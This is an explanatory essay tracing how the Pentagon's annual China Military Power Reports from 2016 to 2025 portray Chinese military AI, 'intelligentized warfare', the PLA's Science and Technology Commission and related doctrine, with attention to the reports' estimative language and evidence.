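# How the Pentagon's China Military Power Reports describe Chinese military AI and the Science and Technology Commission, 2016 to 2025

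## The annual reports, the S&T Commission and the PLA's vocabulary

The China Military Power Report is the usual name for *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, the U.S. Department of Defense's annual report to Congress on China's armed forces. Those forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are the army of the Chinese Communist Party and take orders from the Central Military Commission (CMC), a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. In 2022 one of the Department's own assistant secretaries called the report the most authoritative unclassified account of Chinese military capability and strategy. Few public documents cover the same subjects every year, so the report is a useful record of how official American views of Chinese military AI have changed. The reports also cover the period since January 2016, when the PLA placed the Science and Technology Commission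 (S&T Commission), a body for defense research policy, directly under the CMC.

### What Congress asked for

Congress passes a defense authorization act each year to set the Defense Department's powers and programs. The act for fiscal year 1998 required the Secretary of Defense to submit a single report on the probable course of Chinese military modernization through 2015. The Department submitted *Future Military Capabilities and Strategy of the People's Republic of China* in November 1998. Congress then made the report an annual requirement in Section 1202 of the act for fiscal year 2000, which President Bill Clinton signed on October 5, 1999.

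Section 1202 requires the Department to address the "current and probable future course of military-technological development" of the PLA, and how Chinese strategy, military organizations and operational concepts (ideas about how to fight) will probably develop. It sets a horizon of 20 years, so discussing weapons China does not yet have is part of what Congress ordered. The 1999 list of required topics included Chinese efforts to acquire information, communication, space "and other advanced technologies", by espionage among other means. The list did not name AI, but AI fits under the last phrase.

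The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Military Power of People's Republic of China* (2000), the first of the series, quoted an instruction to cover Chinese "grand strategy" as well as security and military strategy. In October 2009, Congress changed the subject to "military and security developments" through Section 1246 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010. This gave the report its present title, and the Department now also had to cover military training and contacts between the U.S. and Chinese armed forces. The mandate printed at the front of the 2024 edition no longer contains the words "grand strategy", but it keeps the 20-year horizon.

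As the law stood in August 2025, the reporting requirement would end on January 31, 2027. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, Finstad (2025) proposed extending it to January 31, 2030 and adding an analysis of how the PLA might fight a war over Taiwan. The unofficial legislation site congress.wiki summarizes a text that would make the same extension and also add biotechnology to the technologies the report must cover.

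Congress asked for each report "in both classified and unclassified form", and the public sees only the unclassified version. The reports go to the armed services and foreign affairs committees of both chambers. The Pentagon may leave things it knows out of the public version. If that version does not mention a Chinese AI program, this is weak evidence that the program does not exist, and not much better evidence that the Pentagon is unaware of it.

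### How to read an edition

Each edition is named for the year of its release and mostly describes the year before. The 1999 law set a deadline of March 1, but the public versions come out much later, and the delay has grown. infoDOCKET's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2016* (2016) gives May 13 as the release date of the 2016 edition. The Department published the 2020 edition on September 1, the 2022 edition on November 29 and the 2024 edition on December 18. The 2025 edition, in which the Department calls itself the Department of War, came out on December 23, according to *China’s Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute.

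The 2024 edition illustrates the gap. Its stated scope runs "through early 2024", and most of its summary recounts events of 2023. It includes a few later facts, such as a reorganization of the PLA's space, cyber and network forces in April 2024 and an estimate of China's nuclear warheads as of mid-2024, but on the day of release its news was mostly about a year old. Part of the delay comes after drafting. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2022) includes a note on the report's cost dated October 26, 2022, a month before publication. The lag matters more for AI, where a year can separate one generation of systems from the next, than for shipbuilding, where a hull takes years to build.

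The Department also uses estimative language, words that signal how likely a claim is to be true. In the 2024 edition, it writes that a transfer of naval aviation and radar units to the air force "will probably enable better command and control" of China's air defenses, and that China "may also be exploring" non-nuclear missiles of intercontinental range. "Probably" means that the Department judges a claim more likely true than false. "May" means little more than that the claim is possible, while "almost certainly" leaves only slight doubt and a plain "is" presents the claim as fact.

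A single claim can carry several of these qualifiers. The Department adds that the intercontinental missiles would let China threaten the continental United States "if developed and fielded", so the threat depends on China exploring the idea, completing the weapon and then deploying it. A short headline can omit all of these conditions. Comparisons between editions need similar care, because a change from "may" to "probably" suggests that the Department has become more confident but could also come from a new drafter with different habits.

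For AI, the distinction that matters most is between what PLA officers write and what PLA units can do. Here are two sentences, both invented for illustration:

PLA authors write that AI will let commanders decide faster than their opponents. The PLA's combat brigades probably have AI tools that let commanders decide faster than they could two years ago.

Journal articles can confirm the first sentence, which would be true even if no Chinese brigade owned such a tool. Confirming the second requires evidence from exercises, purchases or intelligence, and the Department could be wrong about it. Military writing is decent evidence of what an army wants and how it expects to fight, but poor evidence of what it owns.

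The two can also appear in one sentence. In the 2024 edition the Department writes that the PLA "is pursuing" a new generation of combat capabilities, guided by a "vision of future conflict" that the PLA calls "intelligentized warfare". "Pursuing" is the Department's judgment about Chinese effort, while the "vision" and its name are Chinese ideas that the Department passes on. The sentence does not describe equipment that troops already have, although a quick reader could easily think it did.

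### The S&T Commission

Lt. Gen. Liu Guozhi, a specialist in microwaves, made a statement of the first kind when he was director of the S&T Commission. He predicted that AI would speed up military change and lead to a "revolution in military affairs", the strategists' term for a change in technology that transforms how wars are fought. His prediction carried some weight because the commission manages the PLA's long-range research policy.

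The S&T Commission grew out of older bodies. In 1982 the CMC merged three defense research and industry bodies into the Commission for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, which answered to both the CMC and China's cabinet. In April 1998 the CMC created the General Armament Department to run the PLA's weapons programs, and the old commission's technical leadership became that department's Science and Technology Committee. Xi abolished the department when he reorganized the high command in January 2016. A new Equipment Development Department took over weapons development and purchasing, and the S&T Commission replaced the committee.

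Before 2016, the PLA's scientific advisers worked inside the department that bought weapons. Afterward they answered directly to the CMC, in an organ of the same grade as the buyers. The change in rank matters most because, at least on paper, it gives an adviser who wants money for a technology ten years from use a better chance of a hearing.

The commission manages the PLA's strategy for defense science and technology, leads work on frontier technologies, and promotes cooperation with civilian science. It has a general office, a bureau for innovation and a bureau for strategy. It appears to look for existing advanced technology and to work with the Equipment Development Department on turning it into weapons, and the commission does not equip the forces by itself.

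Liu led the old committee from July 2014 until the reorganization, then served as the new commission's first director from January 2016 to 2021. Vice Adm. Zhao Xiaozhe, a deputy director since June 2018, succeeded him. Zhao was a systems engineer who specialized in the information systems that commanders use to control their forces.

Zhao has since disappeared from the website of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and Liu's name has gone from the membership list of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Caixin's news report *中国工程院撤下军委科技委原主任、海军中将赵晓哲院士简历* (2026). The academies made no official announcement, according to Caixin Global's *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026). The CCP Central Committee's *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), the communiqué of a meeting that ended on October 29, confirmed Zhao's expulsion from the Party for serious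 violations of discipline and law, without describing them. Its list of names does not include Liu, but it does include Zhang Youxia, the general who first headed the Equipment Development Department and later became vice chairman of the CMC.

The purge reached well beyond military science. *Corruption in the People's Liberation Army*, a paper from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, reports that the CMC shrank from seven members in 2023 to two in 2026. In August, Caixin already called Zhao a former director and named no successor.

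### "China's DARPA" and two similar names

Analysts often compare the commission with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the United States founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The Diplomat (2017) credits DARPA with an important role in the internet, GPS and stealth technology. Both bodies sit at the center of their defense establishments, outside the army, navy and air force, and look for technologies that could change warfare before the services ask for them. But DARPA funds and manages research projects, whereas the S&T Commission also has a planning role that DARPA lacks. It is in charge of strategy for defense science as a whole and promotes a national policy on civilian cooperation.

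Some observers also compared the defense science commission of 1982 to DARPA, and in July 2017 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV made the same comparison for the Scientific Research Steering Committee. IBTimes UK's *China sets up sophisticated military research body to rival Pentagon's Darpa* traces the disclosure of this committee to a ten-part documentary about reform that CCTV was airing that month. The PLA had set up the committee early that year without announcing it. The military analyst Elsa Kania was commenting on this committee, not the S&T Commission, when she said that the PLA "seeks to draw upon Darpa's model", a remark that appears in The National Interest's *Is China Getting Ready to Create Its Very Own DARPA?*. The two bodies are easy to confuse because both report directly to the CMC and CCTV said they would work together. The S&T Commission is about a year older. Readers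 who see the phrase "China's DARPA" should check which body it refers to.

The other source of confusion is a civilian body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in March 2023 to coordinate science policy across ministries, research institutes and industry. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang heads it, and it belongs to the Party's Central Committee, outside the military chain of command. English-language writers sometimes shorten both commissions' names to "the S&T Commission", but a text from 2016 to 2022 cannot be about the civilian one.

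### Three stages of modernization

PLA writers divide the modernization of their forces into three stages, and an artillery battalion can serve as an example of each.

**Mechanization** means giving troops engines, armor and modern heavy weapons. The battalion replaces guns that trucks tow into position with guns that drive themselves.

**Informatization** (some editions write the adjective as "informationized") means linking forces through information networks. For example, a drone crew that spots a target can send its coordinates over a data link straight to the guns, instead of having an observer read them out over a radio, as before.

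**Intelligentization** means building AI and related technologies into weapons, command and support. For example, software scans a drone's video, picks out likely targets and proposes which gun should fire at each one.

The stages overlap. A large army can be replacing towed guns in one region while testing target-recognition software in another, so the PLA can enter a new stage before every unit has finished the last one. "Intelligentization" is an awkward translation of *zhinenghua*, which roughly means "making smart" and is unrelated to spying.

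PLA strategists expect "intelligentized warfare" once AI and other new technologies are in general use. The 2024 report defines it as the growing use of AI, big data, quantum computing and other new technologies at every level of warfare. Because this definition covers more than AI, a statement about Chinese progress toward intelligentized warfare may be based on a quantum computing project or a new data center, and only the surrounding details can show whether AI is involved.

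Military-civil fusion is China's policy of moving technology, people and money between its civilian economy and its military. It matters for AI because companies and universities do much of the research, and the PLA needs access to their work.

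## The editions of 2016 to 2019: a new commission, and AI as one technology among many

The S&T Commission was public knowledge before the Department released the 2016 edition in May. In January, The Daily Signal's *Chinese Military Announces Major Changes in Organization* (2016) listed the seven departments, five offices and three commissions of the PLA's new high command, including a commission for science and technology. In the 2016 edition, the Department described the wars that the PLA was preparing to fight as "informationized", and that idea also dominates its account of Chinese strategy a year later.

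### The new high command in the 2017 edition

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2017* (2017), dated May 15, covers a full year of reform. The Department reports that the PLA turned its four general departments into 15 bodies that answer directly to the CMC. It names only two of them in that passage: the Joint Staff Department, which replaced the old General Staff Department, and the Discipline Inspection Commission, which took over anticorruption work. The Department cites anticorruption work as an example of a function that the reform "elevated". The reform also raised the rank of defense science, but the Department does not mention this there.

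The passage mixes description with assessment. Anyone could check the count of 15 bodies against Chinese announcements. The claim that the changes "streamlined command and control" is an assessment, but the Department states it without a qualifier such as "probably", although the new structure was only a year old and had never been tested in war.

The Department may have left the S&T Commission out of this passage because a research policy body, with no troops or wartime missions, mattered less to readers who wanted to know how China would fight. A lack of evidence does not seem to be the reason. The Department gave a separate section to another new organization, the Strategic Support Force, which had both troops and wartime missions and was reportedly in charge of space, cyber and electronic warfare. It did so while conceding that information about the force "is scarce" and relying partly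 on press reports.

Rank may also help explain why the pages on command omit the S&T Commission. The Department printed short biographies of the CMC's members, among them Zhang Youxia, whose Equipment Development Department oversaw weapons programs. The commission's director, Liu Guozhi, had no seat on the CMC and therefore no biography. The 2017 edition covers the defense industry and research in a separate chapter, "Resources for Force Modernization", so the omission does not mean that the Department had overlooked the commission.

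By February 2019, the Pentagon's own education system had produced a clear description of the commission's work. NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the National Defense University in Washington, expected the commission to strengthen "high-level guidance" over the whole process from research to testing and evaluation, and to promote cooperation with civilians. This forecast was based on the commission's place in the hierarchy and does not show that it had moved any civilian technology into a weapon.

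The Department's 2017 account of the CMC reforms does not compare any Chinese organization to DARPA. The edition is dated two months before the Chinese broadcast about the Scientific Research Steering Committee, the other body that has been compared to DARPA.

### War as a contest of networks

In 2017, the Department based its picture of future war on the PLA's "military strategic guidelines", the top-level orders that set what kind of war Chinese forces should prepare for. In 1993, after watching the United States fight the Gulf War, Jiang Zemin told the PLA to prepare for conflict under modern, high-technology conditions. In 2004, Hu Jintao changed the goal to winning local wars "under informatized conditions". The 2015 version shortened the phrase to "informatized local wars" and put more weight on fighting at sea.

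The Office of the Secretary of Defense describes these wars as regional conflicts "defined by real-time, data-networked command". It compares informatization to the American idea of "net-centric" warfare, in which a force gains an advantage by connecting its sensors, commanders and weapons. According to the PLA writings the Department cites, troops who share a nearly live view of the battlefield can act together before an opportunity passes. Enemy networks become targets for the same reason, and the Department lists jamming, cyberattacks, deception and attacks on satellites as ways to deny an enemy information.

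At this point the PLA had not finished the two earlier stages of modernization. Its leaders wanted to complete mechanization and make "major progress" toward informatization by 2020. They also had a mid-century goal of "modernization", which the Department called "unclear" and thought might be tied to matching the U.S. military. The timetable did not include a third stage built on AI.

The most concrete evidence concerns the Integrated Command Platform, an automated command system that the PLA was giving to lower-level units. It let the services communicate and share intelligence, logistics data and weather reports. Commanders no longer had to meet in person to make decisions, and they could send orders to several units at once while on the move. The Department mentions "digital databases and command automation tools", which is the closest this passage comes to AI. The phrase could cover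 ordinary software, such as a program that formats an order and sends it to ten units without evaluating it.

The Department's confidence varies within the same few paragraphs. It states as fact that technical improvements "have greatly enhanced" the PLA's flexibility, but says only that sending surveillance data to commanders in the field "could facilitate" their decisions. Elsewhere in the 2017 edition, it doubts whether the PLA could find targets and pass their positions to missile launchers in time to hit ships beyond the first island chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. The Department believed the PLA's networks had improved, but was not sure that they worked at the distances a war with the United States would involve.

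### Drones and quantum satellites

In the executive summary of its 2017 report, the Department warned that China was seeking capabilities that could "degrade core U.S. military-technological advantages", and that it was acquiring foreign technology through cyber theft, targeted investment and private Chinese nationals' access to it. Most of the examples in the chapters on current forces are visible, physical things.

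Drones are the best example, because later discussions of military AI are often about them. The Department names five models that China displayed at the 2016 Zhuhai air show. One of them, the CH-5, could carry 16 air-to-ground weapons, more than any earlier Chinese drone. The Department also mentions the Shendiao, a high-altitude aircraft that could provide early warning and help with targeting. It describes the drones' weapons, endurance and missions, but does not discuss whether they could choose a route or identify a target without a human operator. A pilot on the ground may control an unmanned aircraft throughout its flight, so the growing number of Chinese drones was not in itself evidence of military AI.

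Quantum technology gets a more explicit mention. China launched an experimental quantum communications satellite in August 2016. The Department itself called it "a notable advance in cryptography research", but attributed the claim that it had "enormous prospects" in defense to the satellite's developer. A satellite launch is a dated public event, which makes it easier to include in an annual report than software being tested in a military laboratory.

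AI has no comparable entry in the annual update, the chapter on strategy or the passages on building an informatized military. The Department uses these parts to explain how the PLA expected to fight and what its forces could already do. AI was not yet part of that explanation, but its absence does not show that the Department dismissed Chinese AI research.

Some PLA officers had already gone further in public. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. That August the CMC's Joint Staff Department, which the Pentagon put at the center of its account of the reforms, argued in the Party journal *Qiushi* that the match had shown AI's potential for planning operations and supporting command decisions. The article stated an ambition, and no commander has the complete information and fixed rules that a Go program works with. But it linked AI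 to command nine months before the date on the 2017 edition.

### The national AI plan and the editions that followed

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan called for China to keep pace with the world's leaders in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the main global center of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

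Most of the plan concerns the civilian economy, but military-civil fusion is one of its six main tasks. The State Council called for universities, research institutes and companies to keep in regular contact with the military, and for both sides to share research results. It wanted AI to support command decisions, military simulations and defense equipment. The passage is short, with no specific weapons, units or military budget. It is good evidence that the government wanted the PLA to benefit from civilian AI, but it contains little about how much the PLA had received.

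Xi Jinping gave the military side of this more weight in October 2017, when he told the Party's 19th congress that China would speed up the "intelligentization" of its armed forces. Official translators rendered the word as "intelligent". Because "intelligent" and "intelligentized" can stand for the same Chinese word, searching the Pentagon's reports only for "intelligentized" will miss some of the term's history.

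The 2017 edition came out too early to cover either the plan or the speech. The next edition, released in August 2018, more than a year after the plan, was the first in which the Department could respond to them. The 2019 edition came out in May, two months before a Chinese defense white paper discussed intelligent warfare, so the Department could not use that document until the 2020 edition.

Even then, AI was listed alongside other technologies. According to a summary of the 2020 edition by the University of Southern California's US-China Institute, China sought to lead in "key technologies with military potential". The list begins with AI, followed by autonomous systems, advanced computing, quantum information sciences, biotechnology, and advanced materials and manufacturing. Several of these overlap, since an autonomous vehicle may depend on AI and large AI models need advanced computing.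 The list describes China's national research goals rather than equipment in service.

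## The editions of 2020 to 2022: intelligentized warfare becomes the frame for PLA modernization

The summary of the 2020 edition lists AI among other technologies. Two pages near the end cover how the PLA approaches "informatization and intelligentization". There the U.S. Department of Defense writes that the PLA expects new technologies to drive a shift from "today's 'informatized' way of war" to an "intelligentized" one. According to the Department, PLA strategists use "intelligentized" to describe using AI in war, together with its "enabling technologies": unmanned systems, quantum information, cloud computing and big data analysis.

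This puts AI at the center, with most of the other technologies supporting it. Cloud computing supplies processing power for AI, big data analytics supplies data, and unmanned systems are machines it can steer. The Department does not explain how quantum information would enable AI.

According to the report, the PLA argues that AI will make combat faster, so commanders will have less time to decide and will need machines to sort and combine incoming information. In this view, the side that can "observe, orient, decide, and act" more quickly will win. The four verbs come from the American fighter pilot John Boyd, so Pentagon readers would have recognized the idea.

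The Department derives a list of things the PLA wants from this argument. Autonomous command systems, software that predicts how a plan will unfold, and decision aids for battlefield commanders would save time. Drone swarms could overwhelm an enemy's defenses. AI could also search networks for weaknesses and manage the use of radio frequencies. Because the enemy will have AI too, the PLA wants the means to degrade it. The Department writes that the PLA "is pursuing", "is developing" or "will seek to use" these capabilities, and in these two pages it does not identify any unit that already has such a system.

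### What the Pentagon added to the 2019 white paper

China's government had written about intelligent warfare in July 2019, in *China's National Defense in the New Era*, its first defense white paper since 2015. The official English text describes AI, quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things as entering military use at a growing pace. It also states that war is evolving toward "informationized warfare" and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

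That short passage in a long document describes a worldwide trend. The white paper describes the PLA itself modestly, as a force that had "yet to complete the task of mechanization".

The Department added that China "seeks to lead the shift" by using military-civil fusion and reorganizing the bodies that do military research and write doctrine. It also supplied a definition and the long list of applications, neither of which is in the white paper. Its list of technologies is nearly the same as the white paper's, except that unmanned systems replace the Internet of Things.

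The additions may be right. The Department credits many of them to "PLA strategists", and Chinese officers had written a good deal on the subject by then. But it does not name the strategists, so a reader cannot tell whether a given idea comes from the high command or from one colonel's journal article.

The Department never connects the two documents. Its special topic on the white paper covers Chinese complaints about the United States, the PLA's growing presence abroad and slipping deadlines, but not intelligent warfare. The next special topic, on intelligentization, does not cite the white paper, although an official government text would have been the best available support for its opening claim.

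### Obstacles and early evidence in the 2020 edition

The special topic ends with difficulties that PLA writers acknowledge. Deciding quickly requires junior officers to make more of the decisions, which "may run counter to" the PLA's centralized habits. AI needs large amounts of good data on foreign militaries. The PLA "probably" will also struggle to recruit and keep people who understand the systems.

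The 2020 edition also reports that PLA media complain of the "Five Incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. The edition does not link these weaknesses to AI, but they help explain the appeal of decision aids. They are also a reason to doubt how much such aids would help, because an officer who misjudges situations may also misjudge the software's advice.

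The hardware in the 2020 edition is a mixed collection:

- The private company Ziyan UAV exhibited armed drones in 2019 that "it claimed" could use AI to navigate, find targets and attack as a swarm.
- China had "made achievements" in unmanned boats with AI, which it planned to use for patrols in the South China Sea.
- Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences "reportedly" built an early AI system to support decisions, which the foreign ministry was trying out with its diplomats.
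- The PLA had tested unmanned tanks.

The first item is a sales pitch, and the third is civilian. The Department describes the tank tests twice. In the passage on AI, it presents them as part of an effort to bring AI into ground equipment. In the passage on the arms industry, it says only that China began testing unmanned Type 59 tanks, a 1950s design, in November 2018. The second description is safer because an unmanned tank, like a drone, may be under remote control.

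### The S&T Commission fades and the Academy of Military Science advances

In the 2020 edition, the Department calls the S&T Commission an "independent high-level defense research body" under the CMC that guides advanced military research and tries to speed it up with both civilian and military resources. In August 2016, the commission signed a five-year agreement with China's national science foundation to cooperate on basic research for defense. The Department calls the two bodies "key advisers on emerging and disruptive technologies".

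The Pentagon report compares only the Scientific Research Steering Committee to DARPA, calling it "modeled on" the American agency. According to the report, the committee and the commission are expected to lead innovation together by advising the CMC on research projects at an early stage.

The word "advisers" is important because the Department names the CMC's Equipment Development Department and a civilian agency that oversees the defense industry, not the commission, as two of the most influential promoters and enforcers of China's science and technology initiatives. The Department also leaves the commission out of its examples of CMC bodies involved in military-civil fusion, even though cooperation with civilian science is part of the commission's job. The special topic on intelligentized warfare does not mention the commission either.

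That topic gives the leading role to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main institute for military theory. The academy had traditionally written doctrine. After a reorganization in 2017 it also oversaw several science and technology institutes, which brought military theorists and technology developers into one organization. The CMC told the academy to drive defense innovation and to make sure that doctrine takes full advantage of AI and autonomous systems.

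The contrast is sharper in the 2021 edition, where the U.S. Department of Defense cuts the section that had described the commission to two summary sentences, neither of which names it, but keeps the passage on the academy almost unchanged. Nothing suggests that the commission had lost its role in China. The whole section shrank, and the Department may have seen nothing new to report about a body that was then five years old.

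### The 2021 edition and the 2027 milestone

The word "intelligentized" appears on the first page of the 2021 edition's preface, and it or "intelligentization" appears three more times in the executive summary. The preface and executive summary of the 2020 edition do not use the word "intelligentized". The Department had previously treated the subject as a special topic at the back of the report, but now used it to help explain the purpose of Chinese military modernization.

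In October 2020 the Party's Central Committee set a new goal for the PLA to meet by 2027, the hundredth anniversary of its founding. In its executive summary the Department stays close to the Party's language, saying that the PLA is to speed up the "integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". In the preface it goes further and says the goal is "broadly understood" to mean modernizing the PLA's capabilities so that they can be "networked into a system of systems" for intelligentized warfare. A system of systems is a set of separate weapons, sensors and command posts that work together as one.

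The Party's phrase commits the PLA to faster progress on three things at once, which even a force still replacing old trucks could achieve. The Department's version describes an end state in which the parts are connected and ready for a new kind of war, and "broadly understood" leaves unclear who understands the goal this way. This is an American interpretation of a vague Chinese goal, though a reasonable one, since networks have been central to PLA planning for years and AI needs the data they carry.

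The Department is also inconsistent about what reaching the 2027 goals would do. It writes in the preface that reaching them "could" give Beijing more credible military options against Taiwan, but in the executive summary that it "would". The Department does not predict in either sentence that China will attack in 2027, or even that the PLA will meet the goals.

The new frame also changed the meaning of older goals such as mechanization, which used to mean engines and armor. In the 2020 edition, the Department doubted that the PLA would "generally achieve mechanization" by the end of that year, citing the white paper's own admission. In November 2020, a Chinese defense ministry spokesperson announced that the PLA had done it. When the Department reported this in 2021, it explained mechanization as modernizing equipment so that it can join networks and use technologies suited to "informatized"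 and "intelligentized" warfare, which made it preparation for the later stages.

The Department's description of Xi's goal of a "world-class" military by 2049 changed in a similar way. In 2020 the Department noted that the Party had never defined "world-class", and it still described the PLA's goal for 2035 as a "fully modern and 'informatized' force". In 2021 it wrote of a "world-class" military "capable of 'intelligentized' warfare".

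### Four concepts for an intelligentized war

The 2021 edition also lists concepts for fighting such a war, paraphrased below because their names are dense.

**Attrition by intelligent swarms** means wearing an enemy down with large numbers of unmanned craft that coordinate among themselves. A ship that carries 50 defensive missiles will run out of them if 80 cheap drones arrive together, even if every missile hits. The swarm is called intelligent because, when the ship shoots down one drone, the others divide up its task without waiting for an operator.

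**Cross-domain mobile warfare** means shifting forces and attacks quickly between land, sea, air, space and cyberspace to gain a positional advantage. For example, a commander whose aircraft cannot get past an air defense radar might disable the radar with a cyberattack before sending them through. AI would help by comparing such options faster than a staff could.

**AI-based space confrontation** applies the same approach to satellites. Software could track thousands of objects, detect when one changes orbit and recommend ways to avoid or interfere with it. The Department reports elsewhere that China was developing missiles, lasers, jammers and satellites for use against other satellites, but that does not show that AI controlled any of them.

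**Cognitive control operations** are meant to influence what people believe and decide. The target could be an enemy commander, who might act on a false picture of the battle, or a whole population.

The last of these most closely matches the practical interests described in the rest of the 2021 edition. The Department reports that the PLA had shown interest in the technology needed for deepfakes, and that in 2019 PLA personnel suggested training algorithms to write content and coordinate fake accounts on their own. It judges that the PLA "will likely" use AI to make its messages better and harder to trace. The interest and the suggestion are still plans rather than operations.

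The report gives only a few lines to what the PLA was actually doing with AI. The PLA had funded projects on machine learning for strategic and tactical recommendations, war games for training, and social media analysis. It had also tested unmanned air, ground and sea systems "with limited AI capabilities", one of the few phrases in which the Department assesses the technology rather than the ambition. The civilian science ministry planned to spend about $85 million on AI research in 2020, divided among 22 tasks that included swarming and decision making. That averages less than $4 million per task, which is enough to fund research but not to equip an army.

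### Multi-Domain Precision Warfare

After the loose collection of concepts in 2021, the U.S. Department of Defense introduced Multi-Domain Precision Warfare in the 2022 edition, which the PLA ranks as its "core operational concept". The U.S. Air Force's *China Military Power Report Examines Changes in Beijing's Strategy* quotes an American official as saying at the time that the PLA had "begun discussing" it. In the following edition, the Department wrote that the PLA "continued discussing" the concept in 2022. The executive summary of the 2021 edition does not mention Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. The doctrinal development it reports is a trial outline for joint operations that the CMC issued in November 2020.

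The National Security Archive, a research library at George Washington University, hosts a widely available copy of the 2023 edition that can be mistaken for the 2022 edition because its cost note is dated October 26, 2022. The text covers events to the end of 2022 and estimates China's nuclear warheads as of May 2023, months after the 2022 edition came out. The Department of Defense's *2023 China Military Power Report* (2023) gives its release date as October 19, 2023, almost a year after the date on the cost note.

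The Department defines the concept there in one sentence, which can be divided into four steps. To see how the steps fit together, suppose American fighters are flying toward Taiwan from a distant base.

1. **Sense.** Chinese satellites photograph the base, radars follow the aircraft and listening stations pick up their radio signals.
2. **Fuse.** A command network combines these reports into one picture. Software matches a radar track to a photograph and a radio signal, and concludes that all three come from the same tanker aircraft.
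3. **Find the weak point.** The software works out that the fighters cannot reach Taiwan and return without refueling. Six tankers therefore matter more than 60 fighters.
4. **Strike.** Missiles hit the tankers on the ground while jammers cut off those already in the air and a cyberattack disrupts fuel deliveries.

Big data and AI are used mainly in the second and third steps. A human commander could approve every strike, so the concept does not require weapons that choose their own targets. "Precision" here refers mainly to choosing the right target, and "multi-domain" to hitting it with whatever combination of forces works best.

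The same official linked the concept to "systems destruction warfare", which the PLA regards as the next way of war. It aims to defeat a force by breaking the connections that let its parts work together, without destroying the parts one by one. Multi-Domain Precision Warfare appears to be a method for doing this, and the Department explicitly defines the target as the United States' system.

The concept's success depends on the third step, where the PLA must know how American forces rely on one another. The shortage of data on foreign militaries, which the Department had noted in 2020, would be most damaging here. The United States could also mislead the software, for instance by parking decoy tankers at one base and flying the real ones from another. The Department describes the concept cautiously, saying that the PLA is "discussing" it and that it "is intended to" work this way.

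The older vocabulary remained in use alongside the new concept. The 2022 edition included a special topic on Chinese views of "information and information dominance", a major subject of the editions before 2020. AI still needs information to find weak points in an enemy's system.

### The Chinese objection

Li Yan, of a Chinese state-linked institute, objects that the Pentagon's reports rest on internet material and speculation. Chinese officials have obvious reasons to dislike the reports, but the criticism is worth testing. The passages on intelligentization are well suited to this because many paraphrase public documents.

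The Department describes Chinese goals and vocabulary well. Xi called for the "intelligentization" of the armed forces in 2017, the white paper discusses intelligent warfare, and the phrase about integrated development in the 2021 edition comes from the Party. The Department also gives the correct dates for the national AI plan, but it slightly overstates the content. The plan aimed to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, which the Department describes as a plan to "gain parity" with them.

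Much of this official material is available online, which makes it easier to check. In August 2019, PLA officers also traveled to Washington to explain the white paper and briefed audiences at the Pentagon.

The charge of speculation is stronger where the Department moves from describing what China wants to predicting what will follow. Its reading of the 2027 milestone goes beyond the Chinese text, as does its judgment, in the 2020 and 2021 editions, that the PLA "would likely quickly benefit" from any scientific breakthrough with a military use. The Department labels that judgment an estimate, and Congress asked for estimates, among other things. But the only support it offers is China's general willingness to deploy new technology and its policy of military-civil fusion. It gives no example of a civilian AI breakthrough that had reached a PLA unit.

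Claims about actual programs are the hardest to test. The Department may know about the PLA's AI projects from intelligence it cannot publish, or from procurement notices that anyone could find. It describes the projects without naming a contract, budget or unit, so outsiders can neither confirm the claims nor show that Li is right.

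## The editions of 2023 to 2025: language models, chip shortages and doubts about fielded systems

The 2023 edition mostly describes 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year. The 2024 edition was therefore the first to cover a full year in which PLA authors could react to large language models, AI systems that produce text and computer code on request. The Department of Defense discusses these models in its pages on influence operations, China's efforts to shape what other people believe.

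The PLA uses the term "cognitive domain operations" for combining psychological warfare with cyber operations to change how a target behaves. According to the Department, PLA publications argued in 2023 that language models could speed up the production of synthetic media, including deepfakes. Chinese military researchers had complained that the PLA lacked people who knew foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing material. This shortage was the practical reason for the interest in language models, since a model that writes natural English could do some of the work.

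The Department traces this interest in deepfakes to 2011, when researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology proposed imitating the voices of foreign leaders to mislead an enemy. In 2018 other PLA researchers concluded that doing so would require better deep learning and language processing. By 2020, the Department writes, parts of the PLA had "reportedly" made a deepfake to mislead the American public. This claim goes further than the 2021 edition, which described only interest and suggestions. The Department does not say what the deepfake showed or whether anyone outside the PLA saw it.

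### Two definitions of intelligentized warfare

The 2024 definition of intelligentized warfare is based on the "expanded use" of AI, quantum computing and other new technologies. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) gives a different definition, in which China believes that the next revolution in military affairs will come when armed forces "fully integrate" AI, big data, advanced computing and other technologies into the joint force.

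The new wording replaces quantum computing with the more general "advanced computing". The change of verb matters more, because any army that buys more software each year is expanding its use of AI, and the PLA could therefore meet the 2024 definition gradually. Full integration is an end state that a force could work toward for a decade without reaching. The Department does not explain the new wording, which may only reflect a new drafter.

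According to the 2024 edition, the PLA expects to have tools for "algorithmic warfare" and "network-centric warfare" in service by 2030, with people and machines sharing the work to different degrees. The 2025 edition does not repeat the date. The Department had already used "net-centric" warfare in 2017 to explain informatization, the stage before intelligentization, so part of what the PLA expects by 2030 is the completion of an earlier goal.

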